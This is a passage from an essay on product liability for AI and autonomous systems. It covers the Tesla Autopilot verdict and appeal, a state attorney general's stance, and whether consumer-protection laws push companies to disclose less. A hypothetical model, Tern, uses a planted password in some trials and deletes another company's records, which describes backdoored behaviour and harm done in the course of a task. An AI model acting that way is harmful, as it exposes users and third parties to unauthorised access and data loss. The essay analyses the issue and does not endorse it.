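The victims' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla replied that McGee was speeding, that he had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. It also pointed out that he had accepted responsibility from the start. Tesla had told drivers in its manual to pay attention at all times.

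Tesla's position resembles the double standard that critics see in AI developers. Tesla credits the car with the driving in the system's name, but holds the driver responsible for the crash in its defence. Both claims could be true, because the system could steer well on most journeys and the driver could still have overridden it on this one.

It's hard to tell how much Tesla's descriptions affected the verdict. The judge dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, leaving the jury to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The name was relevant to both, since people need a clearer warning about a system called Autopilot than about one called "lane assist". But part of the victims' case was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and the jurors could have reached the same verdict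 for that reason.

Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

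Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is therefore trying to make OpenAI pay for overstating its product's safety and to spare Tesla from a verdict in a case that raised a similar complaint. He asked the court to throw out the whole Tesla verdict, so a consistent wish to hold both companies liable within the legal cap wouldn't explain his position.

### The advantage of saying less

These laws have a big advantage over the theories of moral responsibility discussed earlier, because a court can compare what the company said with what the product did and, for some claims, with what the company knew. It doesn't have to decide whether a company can deserve blame or who controls what a model learns.

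But they may also encourage companies to say less. Suppose Larkfield's engineers find that Tern uses a planted password in 3 of 2,000 trials. If Larkfield publishes that figure and an update raises it to 30, the old figure becomes misleading. "We take security seriously" carries much less legal risk, because it's too vague to be false. Larkfield's lawyers would probably prefer that statement, although the figure is far more useful to customers.

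Silence protects a company only up to a point. Leaving out an important danger can itself be deceptive, and a company that knows about a danger may have a duty to warn people. The published figure would therefore also help Larkfield show that it had warned the software firm. Large customers can refuse to buy a product without written promises about it, but ordinary users don't have that bargaining power, so they depend more on laws that require companies to publish their test results.

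Consumers' expectations can fall too. The more often people hear that chatbots give dangerous advice, the harder it becomes to argue that an ordinary consumer expects better. A court that relied only on expectations might then excuse a danger because it is well known. The court can avoid this problem by weighing the design's risks against its benefits.

Even a strict law against false claims wouldn't cover most of the double standard, because a company can take credit in one accurate statement and avoid blame in another without any deception that courts would punish. Larkfield's launch post and incident statement, for example, could both be true.

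These laws also would not do much for the company whose records Tern deleted. It never bought Tern or relied on anything Larkfield said about it, and Larkfield had promised nothing about other people's passwords. The company would still have to prove that Larkfield was negligent.
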